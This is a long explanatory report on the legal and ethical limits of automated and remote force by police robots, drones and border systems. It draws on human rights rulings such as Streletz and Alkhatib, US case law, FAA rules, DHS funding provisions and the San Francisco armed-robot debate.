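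In his 2014 talk, Heyns addressed this conflict by asking whether it is better for fewer people to die in an undignified way or for more to die with dignity. He refused to rank the right to life or the right to dignity above the other, but he warned against simply counting lives. He noted that Germany's Constitutional Court had struck down a law that let the defence minister order a hijacked airliner shot down, partly because the law violated the dignity of the people on board. As a compromise, he proposed letting technology assist human decisions while keeping meaningful human control over every release of force.

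#### How much weight dignity can carry

Philosophers disagree about what dignity means, and some reject its use in arguments about autonomous weapons. *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (Sharkey, 2018) reviews the dispute. Dieter Birnbacher, one of the main critics, does not accept that death by machine is demeaning in itself, but he thinks the dread autonomous weapons cause could violate civilians' dignity. Missiles and remotely piloted drones can cause the same dread.

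Sharkey, a computer scientist who supports a ban, concludes that autonomous weapons offend dignity but are not unique in doing so. She advises campaigners not to rely on dignity alone, and finds arguments based on the technology's limits more convincing. Her advice is now weaker in one respect, because progress in AI is more likely to undermine those arguments than any other part of the case for a ban.

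The argument also covers only killing, whereas most police weapons are meant to be less lethal. Heyns suggested extending it to all force, and imagined how angry striking miners would be if autonomous robots herded them like cattle. His argument from administrative justice seems stronger for pepper gel. Many legal systems require officials to hear people and consider their cases before making decisions that affect them. A later appeal can't undo a burst of gel, so Heyns argued that the person must be able to appeal to the humanity of whoever is about to use it.

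He conceded that the law has rarely explicitly required this official to be human, because until now there was no need. Still, a court could accept the argument without first deciding what a machine understands.

### The case for robotic restraint

Supporters of police robots can argue that the machines would shoot fewer people. Asaro observes in Stanford CIS's *A New York Lawmaker Wants to Ban Police Use of Armed Robots* that officers who kill nearly always say they were defending themselves, "but a robot has no right to self-defense". He asks what would then justify its lethal force. Supporters can accept this point and use it in their favor, because a robot that may fire only to protect somebody else would not have the most common reason for police shootings.

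In 2016 a Minnesota officer, Jeronimo Yanez, shot and killed a motorist, Philando Castile, during a traffic stop. An article in the American magazine Reason (2020) sets out the argument that a robot approaching the car would not have feared for its life and so would not have fired, unless someone had programmed it to. The article rejects the wider case for robot police because that case assumes the programming will be faultless.

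A robot could also take risks that no police chief should ask of an officer. It could move closer to see what a man is holding, or put itself between him and his family and let him hit it. If he shut himself in a room, it could wait all night. In a 2013 UN report, Heyns acknowledged that robots on the battlefield "can shoot second", after someone has fired at them. Sharkey discusses the philosopher Patrick Lin's further point that a machine that need not protect itself might not need to be lethal at all.

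In one encouraging case in 2014, police in Albuquerque, New Mexico, used a robot to release chemical gas into a motel room where an armed man had shut himself in. He surrendered, according to a piece in The New York Times. The robot's cameras could also record what it detected and when, which would help an investigator who otherwise has only the officer's memory. If robots reliably reduced injuries, the duty of precaution might require police to use them.

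#### Autonomous force or remote presence?

Almost all of this supports sending a robot but not letting it decide to fire. A remote operator is as safe as the robot's programmer. The operator can wait, let the man damage the machine, and leave a recording. If the connection fails, the robot can stop, since it has no life to lose.

Autonomy does add speed. Heyns gave the example of a hostage-taker who shows himself too briefly for a human sniper to react. But he also described a way to gain speed while people still choose the targets. Several snipers each choose one hostage-taker, and a computer fires all the rifles as soon as everyone has a clear shot. He thought this could be lawful because a person had chosen every target.

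Operating a weapon remotely does not guarantee restraint either. The drone pilots in Haiti were in no danger from the people they attacked, but their strikes still killed dozens of bystanders. Fear is only one cause of wrongful killing, along with bad information, bad orders and the ease of using a weapon.

A remote operator may make some of these problems worse. EFF argues that an officer on the scene will generally have better information than a remote one, and expects armed robots to increase excessive force. Asaro points to SWAT teams, the heavily armed units that American police created for bank robberies and riots. Police now use them mostly to serve drug warrants, as many as 60,000 times a year. A robot bought for rare hostage crises could come into routine use in the same way.

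The legal standard should also be higher when the operator is safe. The politics blog Duck of Minerva points out that a robot that can deliver a bomb can usually deliver tear gas instead. Police who choose the bomb therefore have less excuse. In Marketplace's *Real-world RoboCop*, the philosopher Ryan Jenkins says that when only the robot is threatened, the argument for lethal force is much weaker or disappears.

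### A distressed man with a knife

Suppose a woman calls the emergency line because her brother is in the car park outside their flat, crying, shouting and holding a kitchen knife. Two neighbours are watching from a doorway 15 metres away. The police send a wheeled robot that carries cameras, a loudspeaker and pepper gel and works without a human operator.

The robot must establish that the man has a knife, which is probably the easiest judgment to automate. The false alarm at Kenwood High School shows the harm a mistake can do. But school cameras scan thousands of unarmed people, so an alert is more likely to be false there than in this case, where the man's sister has already reported a weapon. Suppose half of such calls involve a real knife and the software detects 95% of knives. Even if it wrongly flagged one unarmed man in ten, about 90% of its alerts would be correct.

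Judging whether he is about to attack someone is much harder. A machine can measure his distance from the neighbours and the speed of each step better than an officer can, but if he turns towards their doorway, he may want to hurt them or to go home. Human Rights Watch's 2025 warning about misread voices and faces describes a risk but gives no measured failure rate. AI's ability to describe a video fluently doesn't show that it would succeed, either. The police would need results from realistic encounters, including ones in which the man walks quickly towards people he does not intend to harm.

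He may be a danger only to himself. In that case shooting him would make no sense, and even using the gel would need a strong justification.

Necessity also requires the robot to consider alternatives to force. It could ask the neighbours to go inside and shut the door, which might end the danger to them at once. It could then keep the man talking until a mental health worker arrived. Current AI can manage the conversation, but that does not show it would calm him. Trials with actors would be a safe way to start testing this.

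If he did move towards the neighbours, the robot would have to judge how much force was proportionate. The gel might stop him, or leave him stumbling half blind with a knife. A machine could estimate the chance of each outcome if it had good data on similar cases. But deciding how much risk to impose on a sick man to protect two others is a value judgment, and at present a person would have to make it in advance for everyone the robot might meet.

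Before spraying someone, a machine should normally warn them and give them time to obey. It would then have to determine whether they had understood, which they might not if they were deaf or hearing other voices. Human Rights Watch cites studies in which some speech recognition systems performed much worse for Black speakers, so the machine might also misrecognize the person's answer. The police would have to test such systems separately for each group.

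Finally, the robot must stop as soon as the danger ends. A dropped knife and two raised hands are among the clearer signals a person can give, and a machine might react to them faster than an officer under stress. If the robot had already sprayed him, someone would need to rinse his eyes. Officers or paramedics would therefore have to be nearby anyway, so the police would have little reason to leave the decision to the robot.

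## What limits automated force at borders?

People who cross a border without permission keep their right to life, so a government may not kill them merely to stop the crossing, even if a device does the killing. East Germany used devices to kill people crossing its border, and the European Court of Human Rights condemned the practice in 2001. Most border systems today only detect people, and officers decide whether to use force. In the United States, a funding rule bars the Department of Homeland Security from paying to arm its long-range drones, but the rule depends on a temporary spending law that expires on 11 December 2026.

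### East Germany's self-firing fence

Between 1949 and 1961, about two and a half million people fled East Germany for the West. The East German government responded by building the Berlin Wall and fortifying the much longer border between the two German states. Its soldiers laid minefields along that border from 1961, according to *Model of the PPM-2 infantry mine* (Virtuelles Museum zur Geschichte Mecklenburgs und Vorpommerns).

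They later fixed a device called the SM-70 to the border fence. Stasi Mediathek's *Anschauungsskizzen zu Aufbau und Funktionsweise der Splittermine SM-70*, part of an online archive of East German secret police records, explains how it worked:

1. A funnel-shaped case on the fence held an explosive charge and metal splinters.
2. Tension wires led to a switch in a steel tube below the case.
3. If somebody pulled a wire or made it go slack, the switch closed an electrical circuit.
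4. The charge exploded and threw the splinters into East German territory, where people trying to leave would be.

The SM-70 fits the definition of an autonomous weapon system, although it contained no computer. Once soldiers had armed it, a movement of the wire set off the blast without any further human decision. Its target profile consisted only of that movement, so a child, a deer or a fugitive who had changed his mind could trigger it.

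East Germany denied having such a device. According to Stasi Mediathek, Michael Gartenschläger, a former political prisoner whose freedom West Germany had bought, dismantled one at the fence on 30 March 1976 to prove it existed. East German agents shot him dead about a month later when he came back for another.

The devices could not help the people they wounded. On 14 July 1974 a fragmentation mine badly injured 25-year-old Wolfgang Vogler. Guards dragged him to a lorry 20 minutes later, and he reached a hospital about two hours after that and died there. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Streletz, Kessler and Krenz v. Germany* (2001) describes his case and gives two death tolls for the border. West German prosecutors counted 264 deaths, from gunfire as well as explosives, while a private working group counted 938. East Germany stopped using the mines and automatic devices in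 about 1984, but its guards' orders to shoot stayed the same until the Wall fell in 1989.

### The Streletz judgment

After Germany reunified, its courts convicted three former East German leaders of intentional homicide: Heinz Kessler, the defence minister; Fritz Streletz, his deputy; and Egon Krenz, who led the ruling party in its last weeks in power. Their prison sentences ranged from five and a half to seven and a half years. All three complained to the European Court that Germany was punishing them for something East German law had allowed. The European Convention on Human Rights forbids punishing people for acts that were not crimes at the time.

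The Court unanimously rejected the complaint. It first considered East Germany's own statutes, which described firearms as the most extreme measure, required guards to preserve life where possible, and allowed shooting only in connection with serious crimes. The people who died were mostly young and unarmed, and some carried only a ladder. But the guards had orders to arrest "border violators" or "annihilate" them. The Court held that a practice so contrary to the written statutes could not count as "law", so the leaders could not rely on it.

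The judges also applied the right to life. The killings were not "absolutely necessary", because they did not protect anyone from violence, help make a lawful arrest or put down a riot. East Germany's mines and automatic-fire systems flagrantly infringed fundamental rights because of their "automatic and indiscriminate effect", and so did the orders to the guards.

A lawyer defending a modern border gun could argue that this reasoning does not necessarily apply to it. The Court had to decide whether Germany could punish three men, and it did not rule on every weapon that fires by itself. It also condemned the devices and the orders in the same sentence, so it is unclear how much the automatic firing counted on its own. A gun that fired only at people aiming rifles would not be indiscriminate in the way a tripwire is.

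The rule on killing should be the same whether a border force is keeping people in, as East Germany's did, or keeping them out, as most now try to do. Human rights law protects the freedom to leave any country but gives foreigners no general right to enter one. However, an unarmed man climbing a fence threatens nobody's life in either case.

On the same day, the Court also upheld the conviction of an East German border guard, the broadcaster RFE/RL reported. The guard could have held his fire. The SM-70 removed that possibility, and Heyns feared that autonomous weapons would do the same.

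### Border systems in use since 2010

Five more recent systems differ in how they detect people, whether they can apply force, and which law governs them.

| System | How it finds people | Force | Does the law of war apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US surveillance towers | Radar, cameras and software | None; agents respond in person | No |
| US Coast Guard MQ-9 drones | Cameras and other sensors | None; the drones are unarmed | No, during ordinary policing |
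| Israeli drones at the Gaza fence, 2018 | Operators watching video | Tear gas | Disputed |
| Israeli gun mount in Hebron | A soldier, with tracking software | Tear gas, stun grenades, sponge-tipped bullets | Yes, alongside human rights law |
| South Korean sentry gun | Heat and motion sensors | Machine gun | Yes, if North Korean forces attack |

#### American towers and drones

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) uses towers that search for people without an officer watching the screen. Their radar senses moving objects around the clock, according to ExecutiveGov, a trade publication. Anduril, a military technology company that started out selling such towers to CBP, is one of the main suppliers. Its software continually scans the horizon for people trying to cross, according to The Intercept (2025).

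CBP's commissioner, Rodney Scott, told Congress in 2026 that four suppliers had passed the agency's "autonomy test". The White House wants a network of 890 autonomous towers, including 95 to be built over the following year, according to FedScoop's *DHS moves forward on autonomous surveillance towers at the border*.

These towers belong on the lowest step of the ladder because the software alerts agents, who decide what to do when they arrive. Unlike a school gun alert, a tower's alert indicates only that somebody is there. That may well be correct, but it gives agents no reason to expect a weapon. A dispatcher who changed "three people walking north" to "three smugglers" would be adding a threat that the radar had not detected.

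The Coast Guard planned to buy four unarmed MQ-9B drones with money from a 2025 law, and the 2026 spending act pays for two more. Congressional aides told Roll Call that the service had shared no plans to put missiles on them. The drones differ only in equipment and orders from the MQ-9s that the military uses against suspected drug boats.

#### Tear-gas drones at the Gaza fence

Rasha Abdul Rahim of Amnesty International described the drones that dropped tear gas on protesters in Gaza in 2018 as "semi-autonomous", according to Computer Weekly's *Amnesty International backs campaign to ban killer robots*. That word could describe software that only kept the drones steady in the air, so it does not establish that software chose when to release the gas or whom to target.

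Israel treated the Gaza border protests as part of its armed conflict with Hamas, and its Supreme Court accepted this in May 2018. A UN commission of inquiry disagreed in 2019, finding that the protests were civilian despite some serious violence, so the rules for policing applied to the use of force.

Calling the situation a war would not give soldiers more freedom to use tear gas. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans riot-control agents as a method of warfare but allows them in law enforcement. Israel signed the treaty but has not ratified it, though the International Committee of the Red Cross considers the ban binding on every state.

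#### The gun mount in Hebron

In 2022 the Israeli army installed a remote-controlled weapon mount above a checkpoint in Hebron, a city in the occupied West Bank. The mount, made by the Israeli company Smart Shooter, lets a soldier pick a target on a screen and uses AI to help keep the weapon aimed at it. The army said it was testing the mount for crowd control and would not use live ammunition.

The law of war applies because of Israel's occupation, but Palestinians passing through the checkpoint on their way home are civilians, and ordinary human rights law protects them. The soldier must therefore justify each sponge-tipped bullet by what the person targeted is doing. Better tracking may reduce the chance of hitting a bystander, but it does not help the soldier decide whether it is necessary to shoot a teenager who is shouting.

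#### South Korea's sentry gun

Samsung Techwin, a South Korean manufacturer, developed the SGR-A1 gun to guard the Demilitarised Zone, the strip of land between the two Koreas. South Korea's army tried it there in 2010. The gun detects people by heat and movement and can reportedly ask them for a password. The company said a soldier had to approve any shot, but other accounts describe an automatic mode, so it is unclear whether the gun could have worked as an autonomous weapon.

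An armistice stopped the Korean War in 1953, but no peace treaty followed. If North Korean troops attacked across the demilitarized zone, the law of war would allow South Korea to fire on them because they were enemy soldiers. The gun's designers could also expect far fewer bystanders there than on an ordinary border.

North Koreans sometimes defect across the zone. A civilian who walks south is not an enemy fighter, and the law forbids shooting a North Korean soldier who is surrendering. Defectors would not know the password, so a gun that fired at everyone who failed to give it would shoot people trying to escape, which was the worst feature of the East German fence.

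### Two American funding rules

Congress has barred the Department of Homeland Security, which includes Customs and Border Protection (CBP), Immigration and Customs Enforcement and the Coast Guard, from putting weapons on its long-range drones. It has also told CBP to buy surveillance equipment that needs less human involvement. Both rules are in the department's 2026 spending act, which became law on 30 April 2026.

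#### Section 219 and armed drones

Section 219 bars the department from using money from "this or any prior Act" to buy "long-range unmanned aircraft with kinetic capabilities" or to equip a long-range drone with such capabilities (Congressional Record, 2026). "Kinetic" is military jargon for weapons that do physical damage, such as missiles.

Negotiators from the House and Senate added the ban to keep the Coast Guard's new drones unarmed. Their first version applied to money from any act, which would also have stopped the Pentagon from buying armed drones. Neither party's leaders wanted that, so the House corrected it, Roll Call reported.

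The ban covers only long-range aircraft, so it does not apply to a small drone with pepper gel or a gun on a tower. Section 219 does not define "kinetic capabilities", so a lawyer could argue that the term excludes tear gas. The ban also does not stop the Coast Guard from using an unarmed drone to find a boat and passing the boat's position to the military, which can fire missiles.

After passing the ban, Congress gave the department nearly $70 billion through the Secure America Act of 10 June 2026, including a $3.45 billion CBP account that can pay for air and marine platforms, according to Biometric Update's *Congress opens $69.5 billion pipeline for border tech, biometric expansion*. That act did not exist in April, so it was not a "prior Act" then. A later stopgap law that continued section 219 may have brought the new money under the ban, but the wording is ambiguous. A clear ban would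 cover all the department's money, whatever its source.

#### Section 207 and the meaning of "autonomous"

Section 207 forbids CBP from using its border equipment funds to buy or deploy surveillance systems that are not autonomous. It borrows its definition from a 2025 law, whose text is in AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 90004* (2025), part of an archive of AI legislation. To count as autonomous, CBP's system must have a design that meets three conditions:

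- It applies AI, machine learning, "computer vision, or other algorithms".
- It uses them to "accurately detect, identify, classify, and track items of interest" as events happen.
- It can then make "operational adjustments" without the active involvement of staff or "continuous human command or control".

A camera that automatically turns to follow someone walking would probably satisfy the last condition. The definition does not mention force, so calling a tower "autonomous" does not make it an autonomous weapon. But neither section 207 nor section 219 prohibits CBP from adding a weapon to a tower.

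The definition also sets no maximum rate of false alerts, though it requires the system to be accurate. The 2025 law leaves CBP to test and accept its own towers, although Scott told Congress that outside validators take part in the tests. An officer can still check an alert before agents set out, because the law limits how much the system can rely on people to run it but does not forbid them from reviewing its results. Congress could reasonably have required that check.

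Section 207 restricts less money than it appears to. The 2026 act contained no funding for border technology purchases, according to Painter's (2026) analysis for the Congressional Research Service, *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations*. The rule therefore mainly restricts unspent money from earlier spending acts. The 2025 law separately provided about $6.2 billion for border technology, which CBP can spend until September 2029. Both that law and the Secure America Act contain a narrower rule that covers only surveillance towers on the southwest and northern borders.

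#### How long the rules last

Limits in an American spending act normally expire with the fiscal year unless Congress makes them permanent. The 2026 fiscal year ended on 30 September, and Congress then kept the government running with a stopgap law called a continuing resolution. Painter explains that the old conditions usually stay in force under such a law unless Congress writes an exception. A draft from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) listed the 2026 Homeland Security act among the acts to continue.

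The stopgap expires on 11 December 2026. Senator Mike Rounds, a member of the committee that handles spending, expected another stopgap lasting until February or March (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). An ordinary extension would keep both rules in force, but a new full-year act could omit either of them.

Even then, a limit might still apply to the money it originally covered. For example, the Coast Guard can spend the act's $98 million for MQ-9s until September 2030. But the limit wouldn't apply to new money. For a ban on arming drones to last, Congress would have to put it in permanent law.

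### When may border guards shoot?

Border guards may fire at people only under the same strict conditions as other police. The UN human rights office's 2014 principles on human rights at international borders apply the general UN standards on force to border officials. These principles are guidance, but they follow from the right to life, which binds states directly. Illegal entry may justify stopping or arresting someone, but it is not an imminent threat of death or serious injury.

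The Inter-American Court of Human Rights applied this reasoning to the Dominican Republic in 2012. In 2000, soldiers had chased a truck carrying Haitian migrants that failed to stop at a checkpoint. They fired at it repeatedly, and seven people died. The migrants had not attacked anyone, and the Court found that the soldiers' lethal force was neither necessary nor proportionate.

#### Thirteen shots at an engine

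Shooting at a vehicle can break the rule even if the guards do not mean to hit anyone. The European Court of Human Rights decided such a case, *Alkhatib and Others v. Greece*, in January 2024 and describes it in *When firing several times at a motorboat transporting individuals illegally towards Greece* (2024).

On 22 September 2014, two Greek coastguards saw a motorboat near the island of Pserimos and ordered it to stop. The pilot refused, manoeuvred dangerously and collided with their patrol boat two or three times. The coastguards fired seven warning shots and then 13 at the engine. The boat turned out to have 14 people on board. One bullet struck a Syrian passenger in the shoulder, and another hit Belal Tello in the head. He fell into a coma and died in December 2015.

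The Court unanimously found that Greece had violated the right to life. Its reasons went well beyond the aim of one bullet:

- **The rules were unclear.** Greece had adequate regulations from 2004, but the coastguards had followed older, confidential and less detailed rules from 1992. The government did not explain which rules took priority.
- **Nobody checked for passengers.** The coastguards could have presumed that the boat was carrying migrants, because smugglers often used that route. Seeing only the pilot did not excuse them from checking.
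- **The shots were too dangerous.** Firing at the engine of a moving boat put everyone aboard at risk, and arresting the pilot did not justify 13 potentially lethal shots.
- **The investigation was poor.** Greek investigators never obtained a ballistic report or a proper expert examination of both boats, so they could not settle whether the collisions had endangered the crew.

The judges found the pilot's behaviour, including the collisions, potentially dangerous, but Greece had not proved that it posed a real and immediate threat to the coastguards' lives. A better investigation might have helped the government as well as the family.

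This judgment also bears on the US Coast Guard's practice of shooting out the engines of smuggling boats. The practice is potentially lethal force, despite the service's good record, and whoever gives the order has to know, as far as possible, who is on board.

A drone with a heat-sensing camera could help with that check. At Pserimos it might have shown that the boat was crowded before anyone fired. But a hull or a wet blanket can hide a person's heat, so detecting only one person would not prove that the pilot was alone. An automated gun that hit the engine every time would reduce stray bullets, but someone would still have to judge whether stopping the boat was worth the remaining risk.

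### Frontex and joint operations

Frontex, the European Union's border agency, sends officers to help member states at the EU's external borders. Some work for the agency, and other countries lend it the rest. A 2019 EU regulation governs what they may do.

Officers on a Frontex team need authorisation from the host country to use force. They must follow that country's law, and normally its own border guards must be present. The Frontex regulation adds common rules for the agency's own staff. These rules largely follow the UN standards for police on necessity, warnings and firearms. None of this allows an officer to shoot someone for entering the EU illegally.

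These rules assume the officer is at the scene. The pilot of an armed drone might sit in another country and work for a contractor, with no host-country guard near the pilot or the target. The regulation's ordinary arrangements would suit such an operation poorly. Frontex's surveillance drones are unarmed, so the problem has not yet arisen with weapons.

Responsibility is clearest when a Frontex officer personally injures someone. The host country gives the team orders, applies its own criminal law, and normally pays for damage team members cause. It may recover the money if the officer was grossly negligent or acted deliberately. The officer's home country or Frontex handles discipline.

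Responsibility is much less clear when Frontex supplies only information. Suppose one of its drones finds a boat, software labels it a smuggling vessel, and Frontex passes the position to a national coastguard. The coastguard then fires at the engine and kills a passenger whom the drone's camera had recorded. Frontex can say that none of its officers used force, and the coastguard can say that nobody told it about the passenger. The regulation makes Frontex and member states share responsibility for managing the border but does not explain how to divide the blame for this death.

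The victim's family would also face two court systems. They could bring a case against the coastguard's government in the European Court of Human Rights after trying the national courts. The EU has not joined the European Convention on Human Rights, so they would have to sue Frontex in the EU's own courts in Luxembourg, where they might need the drone's video to show what the agency knew.

Frontex and the host country agree on an operational plan before each joint operation. The plan could name the person who decides what happens after a drone alert, require Frontex to pass on any sign of passengers, and require both sides to keep the video. Greece lost *Alkhatib* partly because its investigators could not show what had happened, so host countries have a strong reason to agree to these terms.

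## What does United States law say about arming police robots and drones?

No federal statute specifically forbids police to arm a ground robot. Flying a drone with a dangerous weapon requires permission from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and some states and cities have their own limits or bans. Nationwide, the Constitution requires any force that police use to seize a person to be reasonable. Courts developed that test for officers who were face to face with a suspect, so it is awkward to apply to an operator watching a screen.

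### The constitutional test

The Fourth Amendment bans unreasonable searches and seizures, and the Supreme Court held in *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985) that shooting a suspect is a seizure. A Memphis police officer had shot 15-year-old Edward Garner in the back of the head as the boy climbed a fence after a burglary, though the officer was fairly sure he was unarmed. The Court ruled that police may not shoot a fleeing suspect unless they have probable cause to believe he poses a significant threat of death or serious injury to them or others. They must warn him first if feasible.

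In *Graham v. Connor* (1989), the Court applied the reasonableness test to all force used in stops and arrests. Judges must ask what a reasonable officer on the scene would have done, regardless of the actual officer's motives. They must allow for split-second decisions and avoid judging with hindsight. They consider how serious the suspected crime was and whether the person posed an immediate threat, resisted, or tried to escape.

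The latest case began in April 2016, when Roberto Felix, an officer near Houston, stopped a car driven by Ashtian Barnes after a radio alert about unpaid tolls. When Barnes began to drive away, Felix jumped onto the doorsill and fired two shots into the car without being able to see inside, killing Barnes. The lower courts looked only at the last two seconds, when Felix was clinging to the moving car, and found the shooting lawful.

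In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected judging an officer's use of force only by the moment of threat. Courts must consider the whole course of events, because earlier events can make a later movement look more or less threatening. The Court sent the case back without deciding whether the shooting was reasonable.

### An operator who is in no danger

A remote operator cannot claim self-defence, so a lawful shot would have to protect somebody else, such as a hostage or an officer near the suspect. The allowance for split-second decisions should also count for less if the operator could have waited.

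*Barnes* helps people injured by a police robot because it lets a court consider why the police sent the robot, how long the operator had been watching, and whether anyone had tried to talk to the suspect.

But the test still leaves police considerable discretion. Federal appeals courts have repeatedly held that officers need not choose the least harmful option, as long as their choice is reasonable. An American court could therefore approve a shot even if pepper gel would have been enough, although the shot would fail the human rights test of necessity. The U.S. Supreme Court also left open whether an officer's own "creation of a dangerous situation" counts against him. That matters if, for example, a police robot rolls towards a frightened man and provokes him into shooting.

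Courts judge force by the facts the officer knew at the time, so a poor camera on a robot or drone could make a bad shot easier to defend. For example, the operator may not know about a child standing just outside the picture. A judge could still find that a reasonable operator would have turned the camera first, but the Supreme Court has not decided such a case.

### When software makes the judgment

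An officer who reasonably believes a software alert about a gun may act lawfully even if the object turns out to be a phone. In Denise Green's case, however, the federal appeals court held that a jury could find her stop at gunpoint unlawful because officers had relied on a license plate reading without checking it. After *Barnes*, a court could also consider whether the officers had already responded to several false alerts from the same system. An error rate known only to the vendor or the police chief would be harder to hold against the officer, though it might support a claim against the city.

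The test is even harder to apply to an autonomous weapon, because nobody decides to use force on the particular person it hits. *Brower v. County of Inyo* (1989) suggests how a court might deal with this. Police had parked a large lorry across a dark road, and a man fleeing in a stolen car crashed into it and died. The Supreme Court held that this was a seizure, because the police had put the lorry there to stop him.

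By the same reasoning, an officer who switches on an autonomous weapon to stop people seizes whoever it stops. A court would have to judge whether switching it on was reasonable, since the officer might know nothing about the person it hit. That decision seems hard to justify anywhere an unarmed person might walk past. This is an inference from *Brower*, which concerned a much simpler device.

The Fourth Amendment may not cover every use of a drone on a crowd. The Supreme Court held in *Torres v. Madrid* (2021) that force is a seizure if police use it with intent to restrain someone, even if the person gets away. Police who drop tear gas to clear protesters from a square intend to disperse them rather than restrain them, and some federal courts have found no seizure in such cases. The protesters must then usually show that the conduct "shocks the conscience", which is much harder than showing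 that it was unreasonable.

### The federal rule on armed drones

The constitutional test mostly applies after someone is hurt, but a federal aviation rule applies before a drone takes off. Section 363 of a 2018 aviation act forbids anyone to operate a drone "equipped or armed with a dangerous weapon" unless the head of the FAA has authorised it. Each violation carries a civil penalty of up to $25,000. Rupprecht Law, an aviation law practice, traces such laws to a Connecticut teenager who attached a gun to a drone in 2015 and later attached a flamethrower.

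A dangerous weapon is anything used for, or readily capable of, causing death or serious bodily injury, except a small pocket knife. This definition clearly covers guns and bombs. It is less clear whether it covers Tasers and pepper gel, which interest police suppliers more.

The best clue to how the FAA would treat armed police drones is its treatment of forestry drones that start controlled fires. Its notice to inspectors, *LOA A130, Authorization to Operate an Unmanned Aircraft System* (2023), classified the fire-starting device as a dangerous weapon. The same notice called the device "a non-lethal weapon", so a manufacturer cannot avoid the rule just by calling its product non-lethal. The notice also refers to a criminal-law definition under which serious bodily injury includes extreme physical pain. A drone with a Taser therefore probably needs authorisation, and one with pepper gel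 may.

Section 363 does not specify who may get an exemption or on what grounds. For the forestry drones, the FAA asked whether the operator could fly safely and securely. Flights had to stay over sparsely populated areas that a government agency had secured, and inspectors checked that the device stopped dropping fire if the drone lost its link or left a set boundary. Under the notice, requests for government flights, which include most police flights, went to a separate office.

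An aviation regulator is a strange choice to decide when police may use force from the air. It can judge whether a drone will fall on someone, but section 363 does not require it to consider what a suspect must be doing before an operator may fire, or to consult the public.

The rule covers only aircraft, so it does not apply to robots on wheels or legs. The FAA also generally does not regulate flights inside buildings, which may explain how schools can test pepper-gel drones in their corridors. The separate ban in the Homeland Security spending act covers only that department's long-range drones.

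### State laws

Guariglia (2026) writes in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do*, an EFF article, that Americans are realising there are "no laws protecting them" from armed police machines. This is nearly true of ground robots in most of the country, but several states restrict armed drones.

North Dakota's 2015 law is the most permissive of these. Rick Becker, a state legislator, had proposed banning all weapons on police drones. After a police association objected, the legislature limited the ban to lethal weapons, so state law still let police arm drones with Tasers, tear gas or rubber bullets. Since 2018, police have needed the FAA's permission for any weapon that counts as dangerous.

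Virginia bans public bodies from deploying weaponised drones. In 2023 Illinois barred police from fitting a drone with a gun, a weaponised laser, rubber bullets, a chemical irritant or any other weapon, lethal or not. Neither ban covers ground robots.

Florida also bans weapons on drones, as Rupprecht Law notes. Yet its legislature paid for the pepper-gel trial at Deltona High School, so lawmakers apparently do not consider the gel a banned weapon.

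California's Assembly Bill 481, passed in 2021, requires police to get approval from their elected local body, such as a city council, before they buy or use military equipment. The law counts drones and ground robots as military equipment even when they are unarmed. Police must publish a proposed policy stating what each item is for. The elected body may approve the policy only after finding, among other things, that no reasonable alternative would keep officers and the public as safe. It then reviews the policy every year, based on a report on how police used the equipment.

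The law gives the public a chance to object before anyone is hurt, but it does not prohibit any weapon, so a council can still approve armed robots.

### San Francisco's reversal in 2022

That law forced San Francisco to hold the country's best-known debate on armed police robots. The police department had 17 robots, 12 of them working, according to TheBlaze, and needed a policy for them. Supervisor Aaron Peskin, who was handling the draft for the city's legislature, the Board of Supervisors, added a sentence barring police from using robots for force against any person. The department replaced it with language allowing a robot to kill when an imminent risk to life outweighed any other force option. Peskin accepted the change, and on 14 November the rules committee unanimously sent the draft to the full board.

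The department said it had no plans to put guns on its robots but might use one to carry explosives to a violent suspect. Its spokesman, Robert Rueca, said having to kill with a robot would be "a rare and exceptional circumstance", according to The New Civil Rights Movement, a news site.

Tifanei Moyer, a civil rights lawyer, objected that the city was debating whether police could execute people without a trial. EFF warned of mission creep, the tendency of police to use equipment bought for emergencies in routine work, citing Predator drones, designed for the military, that flew over protests. The draft also let police bring robots when making arrests or serving warrants, so robots would often be present.

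Har and Lauer reported that the board approved the policy on 29 November by eight votes to three, for extreme situations in which lives were at stake and police had no alternative. Before the vote, supervisors tightened the policy to require that officers first try other tactics or conclude that these would fail, and to let only a few of the most senior officers authorise the robot's use.

Protesters gathered at City Hall despite the conditions, and Gordon Mar, a supervisor who had voted for the policy, said he regretted his vote. On 6 December the board banned police from using robots for deadly force and sent the question back to committee. Gizmodo attributed the reversal to the "fierce public backlash". Oakland, the only other Californian city where police had publicly discussed armed robots under the new law, had already dropped the idea.

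In June 2026, the Electronic Frontier Foundation still described San Francisco's policy as a ban on deadly force by robots. It advised other cities not to copy the policy because the ban doesn't cover pepper spray, Tasers and other less-lethal weapons.

San Francisco police began flying drones regularly in 2024. Lipton and Hussain (2026) say in *EFF to San Francisco Police* that the flights outpaced the department's written policy and evaded local and state oversight. The department proposed a new drone policy in 2026. If police can expand a drone programme faster than they write rules for it, a yearly review may come too late.

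### Should police be able to disable people by drone?

EFF wants a ban that covers less-lethal force as well. In *Lawmakers Must Act Now to Prevent Armed Police Drones*, Guariglia (2026) asked in June for a rule that stops both drones and robots from causing any bodily harm, whether by ramming, spraying or shooting someone. EFF also wants cities and states to refuse to buy weaponised models. It wants limits on the use of multi-purpose machines because police can arm a machine they already own, as they did in Dallas.

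Police groups and their allies reply that a disabling weapon on a machine can save lives. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, used this argument in September 2024 when he vetoed a bill that would have banned armed robots, including those used by police. According to Police Magazine (2024), he pointed out that police sometimes use remote-controlled robots with less-lethal force to get armed suspects out of a building.

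A serious objection to EFF's proposed ban on all bodily harm is that it probably would have stopped Albuquerque police from using a robot to gas an armed man out of his motel room in 2014. They might have had to send officers to the door or wait much longer. But EFF's fear of mission creep is also reasonable, given how often SWAT teams now serve drug warrants. A law could allow gas from ground robots in sieges and nothing more, though police would then press for further exceptions.

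#### What the De-escalation Drone bill covers

The main federal proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deescalation Drone Pilot Program Act of 2025* (2025), would order the FAA to set up a pilot programme for police drones with "nonlethal weapons". The bill defines these as weapons designed to "immediately incapacitate" people while minimising deaths and permanent injuries, although de-escalation normally means calming someone without force.

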